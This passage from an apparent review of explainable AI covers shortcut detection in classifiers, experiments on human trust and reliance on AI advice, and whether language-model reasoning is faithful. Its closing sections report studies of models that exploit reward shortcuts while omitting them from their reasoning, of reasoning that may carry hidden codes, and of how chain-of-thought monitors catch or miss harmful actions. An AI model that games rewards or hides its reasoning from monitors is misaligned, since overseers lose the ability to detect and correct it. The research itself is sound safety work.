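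Ordinary tests are even weaker at exposing faults. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, explains that splitting one dataset into training and test portions cannot detect a shortcut, because both portions contain it equally, and the shortcut may even improve the score. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to recordings of happy speech, and the AUC for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

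But a well-chosen test can expose a shortcut without any explanation. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which classifiers detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings. That result is enough to show that something is wrong. Someone had to think of testing the silence, though, and explanations can help by suggesting what to test.

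### Experiments with planted faults

Reports of explanations exposing faults leave out the faults that everybody missed, so to find out how often explanations work, researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether the explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and assessed a wide range of attribution methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model.

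| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: all birds against sky, all dogs against bamboo | They highlighted the background | Gave median ratings of 2 or 3, with some still recommending the model |
| Wrong labels on 10% of training pictures | They looked much as they did with correct labels | Rejected the model, mainly because of its predictions |
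| Random weights in the network's upper layers | Guided Backpropagation and similar methods hardly changed | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Pictures of a kind the model had not learned | They sometimes looked like those from a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

People most need an explanation when a model relies on a shortcut, because its predictions look right. The heatmaps also showed this fault best. Most testers noticed that the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they rejected this model less firmly than models that made obvious mistakes. The median ratings for a sound model were 3 or 4, depending on the explanation method.

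The researchers in that experiment knew which shortcut to look for, but hospital staff usually don't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to X-rays of hands and knees and to pictures of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with it, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

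When an engineer knew about the tag or the stripes and examined pictures containing them, heatmaps from the faulty models highlighted those features. No heatmap method reliably revealed the blur. The researchers also tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a user-specified concept. It detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur, and it could only test for concepts somebody had thought of.

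Sound models also caused false alarms. To measure these, the researchers gave sound and faulty models pictures with a tag, then scored how closely each heatmap resembled one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. They did not count how often false alarms occurred.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
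| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more in the sound model than in the faulty one, so a reviewer could have learned almost nothing from the highlighting about which model she had. She would have to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changed.

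Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps but had no warning about shortcuts gave it a 3 and the sound model a 4. The heatmaps helped somewhat, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people did not clearly reject the faulty model. Its median rating fell to 2 only when the researchers had warned people about possible shortcuts and shown them results from TCAV.

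The claim that explanations are poor at revealing unknown shortcuts is open to dispute. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and concludes that some post hoc explanations may be effective. The 2022 experiments are compatible with that view. On hand X-rays without a tag, the plain-gradient heatmaps of the faulty and sound models had a similarity of only 0.37, which is weak by the paper's own scale, so the fault apparently affected the heatmaps even without the tag. But an engineer with a single model has no sound model to compare it with, and two sound models might also produce different heatmaps.

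### From single explanations to systematic searches

More recent work tries to search a model's behaviour systematically, so that less depends on which explanations someone happens to open. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a heatmap can look valid only because the image lacks the shortcut. In the intensive-care example, only 6% of the patients come from Hospital B, so a developer who opens n charts at random has a 0.94ⁿ chance of seeing none from that hospital. That chance is 54% for 10 charts and about 5% for 50.

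Grouping explanations automatically makes it practical to review thousands of them, but it doesn't always work. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, which groups explanations this way, on small image datasets in which the shortcut and the label almost always occurred together. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were very rare. Medical datasets are often difficult in similar ways.

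They had more success with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). This method changes a picture just enough to flip the model's prediction, and a "teacher", ideally a human expert, then judges whether the new prediction is right. Suppose a classifier changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the altered picture has a bolder watermark, though the mouth is the same. The teacher rejects the new answer, and the altered picture is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". The teacher only needs to recognise a smile, not suspect the watermark in advance, so the method partly solves the problem of unknown shortcuts.

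CFKD improved performance on new cases more consistently than the other methods in the comparison, and methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't. Bender helped develop CFKD, so confirmation from another group would be valuable. The comparison also tested repairs to models in which the researchers had planted a shortcut, and repairing such a model is easier than finding out whether a model has a shortcut.

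*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) finds that foundation models, which are large models trained on vast and varied data, still learn shortcuts. It adds that attribution methods can miss important ones, such as sensitivity to geometric changes in an image. An attribution heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, so it is poorly suited to a fault that has no particular location.

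Researchers have also become more careful about what counts as a planted fault. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) trained classifiers on sounds with a misleading background, such as wind behind birdsong, and grouped their explanations to look for the shortcut. Before judging the search, the researchers tested each classifier on sounds with and without the background. Four of the five depended on it, but the one trained on dog sounds with a clock in the background showed no evidence of doing so. Without this test, the researchers might have blamed the search for finding no shortcut in that classifier.

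Shortcuts also vary in strength. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) puts a coloured patch on varying proportions of dog pictures. As the proportion rises, the model gets worse at recognising ships with the patch and dogs without it. A search that catches a shortcut at its strongest may miss a weaker version that still harms some patients.

As of late 2026, explanations can reveal a visible shortcut if people examine the right cases, and automatic grouping and counterfactuals make people more likely to examine those cases. The evidence is much weaker for shortcuts that nobody has foreseen and that don't show up in one place. None of these studies gives a general detection rate that a hospital could apply to its own model.

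### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a hospital has 200 candidate models, 100 fit for use and 100 unfit, and examines explanations for each. The explanations show heavy use of the hospital code in 40 of the unfit models and 5 of the fit ones. The other 60 unfit models have different faults, or their explanations miss their use of the code. The 5 fit models may be false alarms, or they may use the code in a setting where referral habits won't change.

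| Result | Unfit models | Fit models | Probability that a model is unfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Heavy use of the hospital code | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| No heavy use | 60 | 95 | 39% |

Finding heavy use raises the estimated probability that a model is unfit by 39 percentage points, while finding none lowers it by only 11. The likelihood ratios in favour of unfitness are 8 and about 0.63, respectively. One well-supported fault can make a model unsuitable, but a model without that fault may have others.

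The 89% figure gives the hospital good reason to hold the model back, but it should test the effect of changing the code and call Hospital B before discarding the model. In the horse and X-ray cases, the researchers also altered the pictures, which confirmed what the heatmaps suggested.

A clean explanation could be stronger evidence if the hospital knew how well its search worked. To find out, it could train some networks that rely on the code and others that don't, confirm the difference by changing the code, and ask reviewers to search them all without knowing which are which. Suppose the reviewers flag 95% of the networks that rely on the code and 5% of the others. If they then search a new model and find nothing, that is evidence that the model doesn't rely on the code, because they would probably have flagged it if it did.

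A clean result is informative only about the shortcut the search was looking for. Suppose that of 400 new models, 200 are fit, 100 are unfit because they rely on the hospital code, and 100 are unfit for other reasons, such as missing severe illness in young patients. The search gives a clean result for 190 of the fit models, 5 that rely on the code and 95 with other faults, or 290 in total. For a model with a clean result, the probability that it relies on the code falls from 25% to under 2%, but the probability that it is unfit falls only from 50% to about 34%. Even that drop assumes that natural shortcuts are as easy to find as planted ones.

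## What explanations do to people's trust and decisions

A reviewer searching a model for shortcuts can open hundreds of charts and rerun the network whenever one looks odd, but the doctor treating the 74-year-old has one chart and a few minutes to decide whether 70% is the right risk for this patient. Many experiments have studied people in the doctor's position. Their results look contradictory, partly because some measure how people feel about a system and others measure what they do with its advice.

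### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, in which people rate a system's reliability or helpfulness on a five- or seven-point scale. Trust can change from case to case, so Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every decision. The trust people report may not match their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues on clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI advice but rely on it anyway.

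Researchers measure reliance by comparing people's decisions with the AI's advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured one or both. In 20 of them, people answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Researchers calculate reliance in several ways, which can give quite different figures for the same decisions.

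In an invented example, a doctor predicts which of 100 patients will need intensive care, then sees the model's yes-or-no prediction for each. Her own predictions are right for 74 patients and the model's are right for 80. They agree on 70 patients and are both wrong about 8 of them. On the 30 patients where they disagree, the model is right about 18 and the doctor about 12.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
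|---|---|---|
| She switches when the model is right | 12 of 18 (67%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| She switches when the model is wrong | 6 of 12 (50%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Switch rate | 18 of 30 (60%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |

With explanations, she follows the model far more often, but her accuracy stays the same because four more switches are right and four more are wrong. An experimenter who reported only the switch rate would miss this. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two separate measures, which 10 of the 22 experiments use. Relative AI reliance is the share of her own errors that she corrects when the model is right, which is 67% without explanations. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps a right answer when the model is wrong, which falls from 50% to 17% with explanations.

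An older method counts every case where the model and the person's final answer are both wrong. Without explanations, that happens for 14 of the model's 20 errors, so her over-reliance is 70%. But she had made 8 of those mistakes before she saw any advice. Srinivasan and Thomason count only disagreements, which would give 50%. Anyone comparing over-reliance figures from two papers needs to know which method each one used.

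Raees and Papangelis also found that seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI, and that 20 tested lay people or online workers. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people with no professional stake in the task.

### The correlation between explainability and trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled the results of 90 studies in a meta-analysis. Using a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies, they found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squaring this gives about 0.04, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variance in trust. Elsewhere the paper gives the correlation as 0.194.

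Results vary widely around this average. The paper's I² statistic is 78%, meaning that roughly that share of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The true correlations have an estimated variance of 0.009, or a standard deviation of about 0.095, so in 95% of similar settings the true correlation would lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. A hospital that added explanations to its model could find a noticeable relationship between explanations and trust, or almost none.

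The selection of studies is another reason for caution. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust". This search might have missed experiments that measured only reliance. They kept 90 of 1,305 records, mainly by excluding studies that lacked the statistics they needed. Their funnel plot, which compares results with their precision, showed little sign of publication bias, but it can't show what the search missed. They also say that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews and observation, and it is unclear how those studies produced a correlation.

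Even a perfect meta-analysis of this kind could not show whether the systems were trustworthy, since the correlation could be 0.196 for either excellent or useless systems. Atf and Lewis advise designers to make the system more trustworthy instead of trying to manipulate trust.

More trust isn't always the aim. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, want clinicians to trust AI enough to use it, but not so much that they defer to it when it is wrong. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that explanations improved clinicians' trust-related attitudes in four studies, worsened them in three and had no effect in three. In some cases trust fell because the explained advice was incorrect. A hospital would want trust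 to fall in those cases, but the fall counts against explanations when they are judged by their correlation with trust.

Trust affects decisions. When the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment trusted a simulated AI highly, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

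### Whether explanations improve decisions

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. Even an explanation with no useful content will raise people's accuracy if it persuades them to follow such an AI more often.

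Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. When the researchers also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most, people scored 88%. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement on any of the three tasks.

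Explaining the AI's answer had two opposite effects that the overall scores did not show. For beer reviews and logic questions, it made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

Later experiments with language models produced similar results. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles that involved choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The students first answered alone. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap.

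| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With an explanation added | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation that followed raised only their confidence. The sample was small, and the explanation may have had less effect because the students saw it after deciding what to do with the AI's answer.

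A second experiment avoided the latter problem by showing 100 students all the information at once. Students without AI scored 24.6%, and those with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between the kinds of AI support. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, the differences in error correction were just short of statistical significance.

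In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations slightly raised appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than wrong, people can improve their score just by following it more often.

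### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it takes effort. If an explanation takes as long to check as the problem takes to solve, many people won't check it. Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

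The highlighted path reduced over-reliance for large mazes, which take much longer to solve, but made no difference for small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but were tedious to follow, and people who got them relied on wrong answers as much as people who got no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

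These results fit a simple rule. A person checks the AI's answer if

p × d × L > c,

where p is her estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss if she misses it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose p is 20%, d is 90% and a correct answer pays 50 cents, so a check is worth 9 cents to her. If solving a large maze takes 15 cents' worth of effort and tracing a highlighted path takes 5 cents' worth, she will trace the path but not solve the maze herself. If a correct answer pays only 1 cent, a check is worth less than a fifth of a cent and she will accept the AI's answer.

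An explanation can change two of these quantities. The highlighted path lowers c, which makes checking more attractive. A fluent argument may also lower p, her estimate of the chance of error, by making the answer sound well reasoned. If p falls from 20% to 5%, a check is worth only 2.25 cents and she won't trace the path. This helps explain the mixed results, because the same explanation can make an answer easier to check and make people feel less need to check it.

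Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations help in decisions of this kind only as far as they let people verify the answer. They classified 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such an improvement, and in those the AI's answer and confidence alone had been enough to produce it. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing what had worked may have affected their judgement of what counts as verifiable.

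By their argument, an explanation's usefulness is also separate from its fidelity to how the AI works. People can check a highlighted path through a maze against the walls, whether or not the AI found the exit that way. An attribution chart may describe the network perfectly and still not tell the doctor whether the 74-year-old will need intensive care. Nobody can verify that at his bedside, because it hasn't happened yet. She can check some of the inputs, though. If the chart gives oxygen 15 points and shows the reading and the time, she can measure it again.

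Cohen and colleagues found a clear benefit from explanations in their third experiment, which used logic questions from the law school admission test. Each of the 80 students answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. The students given explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2%, against 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%, against 27.5%), though they still missed more than half of its errors.

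Cohen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because readers can compare a written argument with the wording of a logic question, but have to translate it into shapes for a visual puzzle. The two experiments also used different AI models, however. In Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, explanations of at most two sentences did not help people with logic questions. One of the researchers had also written a supporting argument for every wrong option, in the same tone as the explanations of the right ones. Those arguments gave people a reason to believe a wrong answer but little help in checking it.

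### When people can consult the evidence

Many AI search tools now offer both an explanation and the documents behind it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use the two. In the study, 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. The system was wrong about half of them. For each claim, people could open two evidence documents, and then chose to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

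People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and explanations made no significant difference to either figure. But explanations made people less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who saw explanations of uncertainty. Some people used the explanations as summaries of the evidence, which may be a sensible way to save effort unless the explanations misrepresent the documents.

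People who trusted the system more were more likely to say they had used its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and less likely to say they had used the evidence (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust may lead people to check, but finding errors in the documents could also lower their trust.

The paper's figures on trust appear inconsistent. Across all participants, trust had a correlation of 0.425 with using the AI's verdicts, but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative. Pooling groups can reverse a correlation only if their averages differ a lot, and these groups had similar levels of trust and reliance. One set of figures is almost certainly wrong, so the other correlations with trust need confirmation too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) does not provide it,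 because the thesis reprints the same study.

### Experiments with clinicians

Explanations have had mixed results in medicine, even though clinicians might be better at using them than online volunteers, because they know more about their work than the volunteers know about beer reviews or mazes. Of 13 medical studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, but it offers little support for assuming that an explanation will help.

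The AI's answer, rather than its explanation, often provides most of the benefit, as in the puzzle experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and adding explanations did not reduce it significantly further.

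The ultrasound averages hid large differences between clinicians. Explanations helped some and made others less accurate. Those who improved tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, so the clinicians may have had some sense of when an explanation was useful to them. But they had no training in this task, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop in accuracy includes the effect of the bad advice itself, so it shows that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians from that advice, not that they reduced accuracy further.

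*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites Prinster and colleagues, who found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations of features in the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. The first kind may be easier to check because it shows a radiologist where to look.

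People's ability to check an explanation also depends on what they know. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, some from language models, made lay people more inclined to accept the AI's advice uncritically. Experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians, junior staff used the system to structure their analysis, while experts used it to challenge the AI's reasoning. A hospital that tests explanations only on its consultants may therefore overestimate how well those explanations protect its trainees from wrong advice.

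Under-reliance on AI is sometimes a bigger problem than over-reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites studies of AI systems that give second opinions, in which clinicians rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. An explanation that only persuaded these clinicians to accept the AI's advice could still improve their decisions on average.

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance by adapting explanations to the user's trust. The AI gave reasons for its answer when a user's trust rating fell below 5 out of 10, and reasons the answer might be wrong when the rating rose above 8. Among lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when it was high. When the AI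 gave supporting reasons every time, the doctors' diagnoses became less accurate.

Some of the benefit may come from having time to think. In a separate test on science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason made people with high trust in the AI wait 10 seconds before they could accept its answer. The pause reduced over-reliance without any explanation. Adapting the AI's behaviour to a user's trust also requires a current measure of that trust, and the researchers could not infer it accurately from how people used the system. A hospital that adopted their method would therefore have to keep asking its doctors to rate their trust.

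## Explanations from and of large language models

Srinivasan and Thomason's AI could give reasons for or against its own answer, depending on how much the user trusted the AI. A program that can do both can produce reasons that played no part in reaching the answer. This is a general problem with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many now write a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. It reads like a rationale, in ISO/IEC's sense of an account of what caused a decision, but it may be only a justification.

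Some researchers test that written reasoning by experiment. Others bypass it and study the calculations inside the network, a field known as mechanistic interpretability.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers can't look up a model's real reasons and compare them with the written ones, so they supply a reason themselves. They ask a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

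Turpin and colleagues used this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For one hint, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, and such hints lowered their accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias.

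A test of whether a model discloses the hints that change its answers has to allow for answers that change by chance. In an invented example, a language model reads the notes of 100 patients and can recommend discharge, a general ward, a high-dependency unit or intensive care. It recommends intensive care for none of them. The tester then adds a line to the notes: "The night porter thinks this patient needs intensive care." The model switches to intensive care for 40 patients and mentions the porter in 9 of those cases. It also switches 8 patients to options the line did not suggest. Each patient had two such options, which makes about 4 switches per option. About 4 of the 40 switches to intensive care were therefore probably chance, and the model disclosed the hint in 9 of the remaining 36 cases, or 25%.

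Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied a correction of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

corrected rate = raw rate / (1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)).

Here n is the number of options, p is the share of answers that switch to the hinted option, and q is the share that switch to any other option. The researchers tested two models trained to reason at length, with six kinds of hint. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the work, the hints pointed to wrong answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the range as 1–20%, which fits many of the individual settings better than the averages.

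Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is more worrying for anyone who wants to catch misbehaviour. They trained models on tasks where an illegitimate shortcut earned full marks. The models learned to use it on more than 99% of questions, yet in five of the six tasks their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions, without artificial hints. A model might be asked whether one river is longer than another, and then asked again with the rivers swapped. Some models answered yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o-mini rationalised in this way at a rate of 13%, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model did not mention most of the hints in Chen and colleagues' tests, so a model can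 do well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) draw on results like these in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* to argue that chains of thought can mislead, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Part of their argument is that a language model runs many calculations in parallel, while its written reasoning is a single line of argument, so there is no reason to expect the two to match. They also reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that about a quarter treated it as a way of interpreting the model. They would keep using chain of thought for communication, but they want other evidence, such as experiments on the network, before anyone relies on it as an explanation.

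A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), objects to the hint test because any short account of a large calculation leaves things out, so a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also disclosed hints much more often when they were allowed to write more, up to 90% of the time in some settings. But a lack of space can't fully explain the omissions, because Chen and colleagues found that chains omitting a hint were longer on average than chains disclosing it.

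The reply is right that an incomplete explanation is not the same as a false one. NIST's tornado warning, for example, was incomplete but perfectly good. But the importance of an omission depends on which factor the model leaves out. Suppose a porter's opinion decided the model's advice about a patient, but the chain of thought discusses the patient's oxygen and age at length and never mentions the porter. The doctor then lacks the one fact that would have made her reject the advice.

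A more practical defence is that written reasoning can be useful without being complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argued this in 2025 in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. Its researchers gave models hints that took some work to decode. When a model had to work through a hint to use it, the steps nearly always appeared in its chain of thought.

### Reasoning that a model needs

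METR's result depends on a difference between reasoning that accompanies an answer and reasoning that produces it. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can write out a derivation afterwards, and a mistake in it won't change her answer. To multiply 4,837 by 296, she has to work it out on paper, so a mistake in the working will carry through to her answer.

Lanham and colleagues tested the faithfulness of language models' reasoning in 2023 by cutting short or paraphrasing their chains of thought, or inserting mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the right answer after the reasoning had been cut off or corrupted, which means that in those cases at least part of the text wasn't needed for the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) concludes from this work that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is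 laid out, as well as on the model.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to match its computation, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The network settles the answer, then the text rationalises it | Add a hint that changes the answer | The text omits the hint |
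| The network needs the extra steps, but the words don't describe what it does in them | Delete or alter parts of the text | Performance doesn't change as the words imply it should |
| The choice of words carries a hidden code | Paraphrase the text and keep its meaning | Performance drops |

A model may need its chain of thought even when a reader can learn nothing from it. Each word a model writes gives the network another round of computation, whatever the word is. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues trained small models to solve certain puzzles by writing rows of meaningless dots, and the same models failed without them. A model's need for its chain of thought therefore doesn't establish that the chain is faithful, but it makes this more likely when the task is hard and the text is ordinary language, since the model then has to store its intermediate results somewhere and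 the text is the obvious place.

Measurements of faithfulness from 2026 vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites tests of 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. The training method predicted the score better than the model's size did. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning steps lose their influence on the answer beyond 70–85% of the way through the chain, and that training a model only for correct answers can lower faithfulness by 10–14 points while accuracy stays the same. Chen and colleagues had found that such training raised faithfulness at first and then stopped helping. The studies used different measures, so the two findings may not conflict, but neither suggests that training for accuracy alone will make a model's explanations faithful.

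For the most capable models, most figures come from the developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's scores for unfaithful reasoning show some in every one of its models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's results went the other way. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said that the range of tasks the model could do without a chain of thought had "greatly expanded". OpenAI also found the model much better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning contains. A model would need this ability to deliberately mislead people who read its reasoning, but having it doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful.

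Press reports attribute GPT-6 Astra's independence from written reasoning to a "looped" design, which runs text through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. OpenAI has not confirmed this outright. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, but found its reasoning legible and informative.

### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

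Developers mostly use chains of thought to catch harmful actions, which doesn't require a full explanation of every output. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and raises an alarm if it finds, say, a plan to disable a security check. Davies and Bearman want developers to report how much the reasoning adds to what a monitor could learn from the model's actions alone.

In a hypothetical example, a model carries out 10,000 tasks and does something harmful in 100 of them. A monitor that checks only the model's actions catches 60 of the harmful cases, and one that also reads its reasoning catches 85. Each raises false alarms on 198 harmless tasks. With actions alone, the chance that a task without an alarm was harmful is 40 in 9,742, or 0.41%. With the reasoning as well, it is 15 in 9,717, or 0.15%. The absence of an alarm from this monitor is evidence that a task was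 harmless, because the developer knows what share of harmful tasks the monitor catches.

The estimate holds only while harmful plans in use resemble those in the test. A developer can unintentionally undermine that resemblance. If training penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists this kind of grading pressure on the reasoning among the matters in Anthropic's August 2026 report. A monitor can also fail when the model isn't hiding anything. An agent that convinces itself that a live computer system is a simulation will write sincere, reassuring but false reasons for breaking into it.

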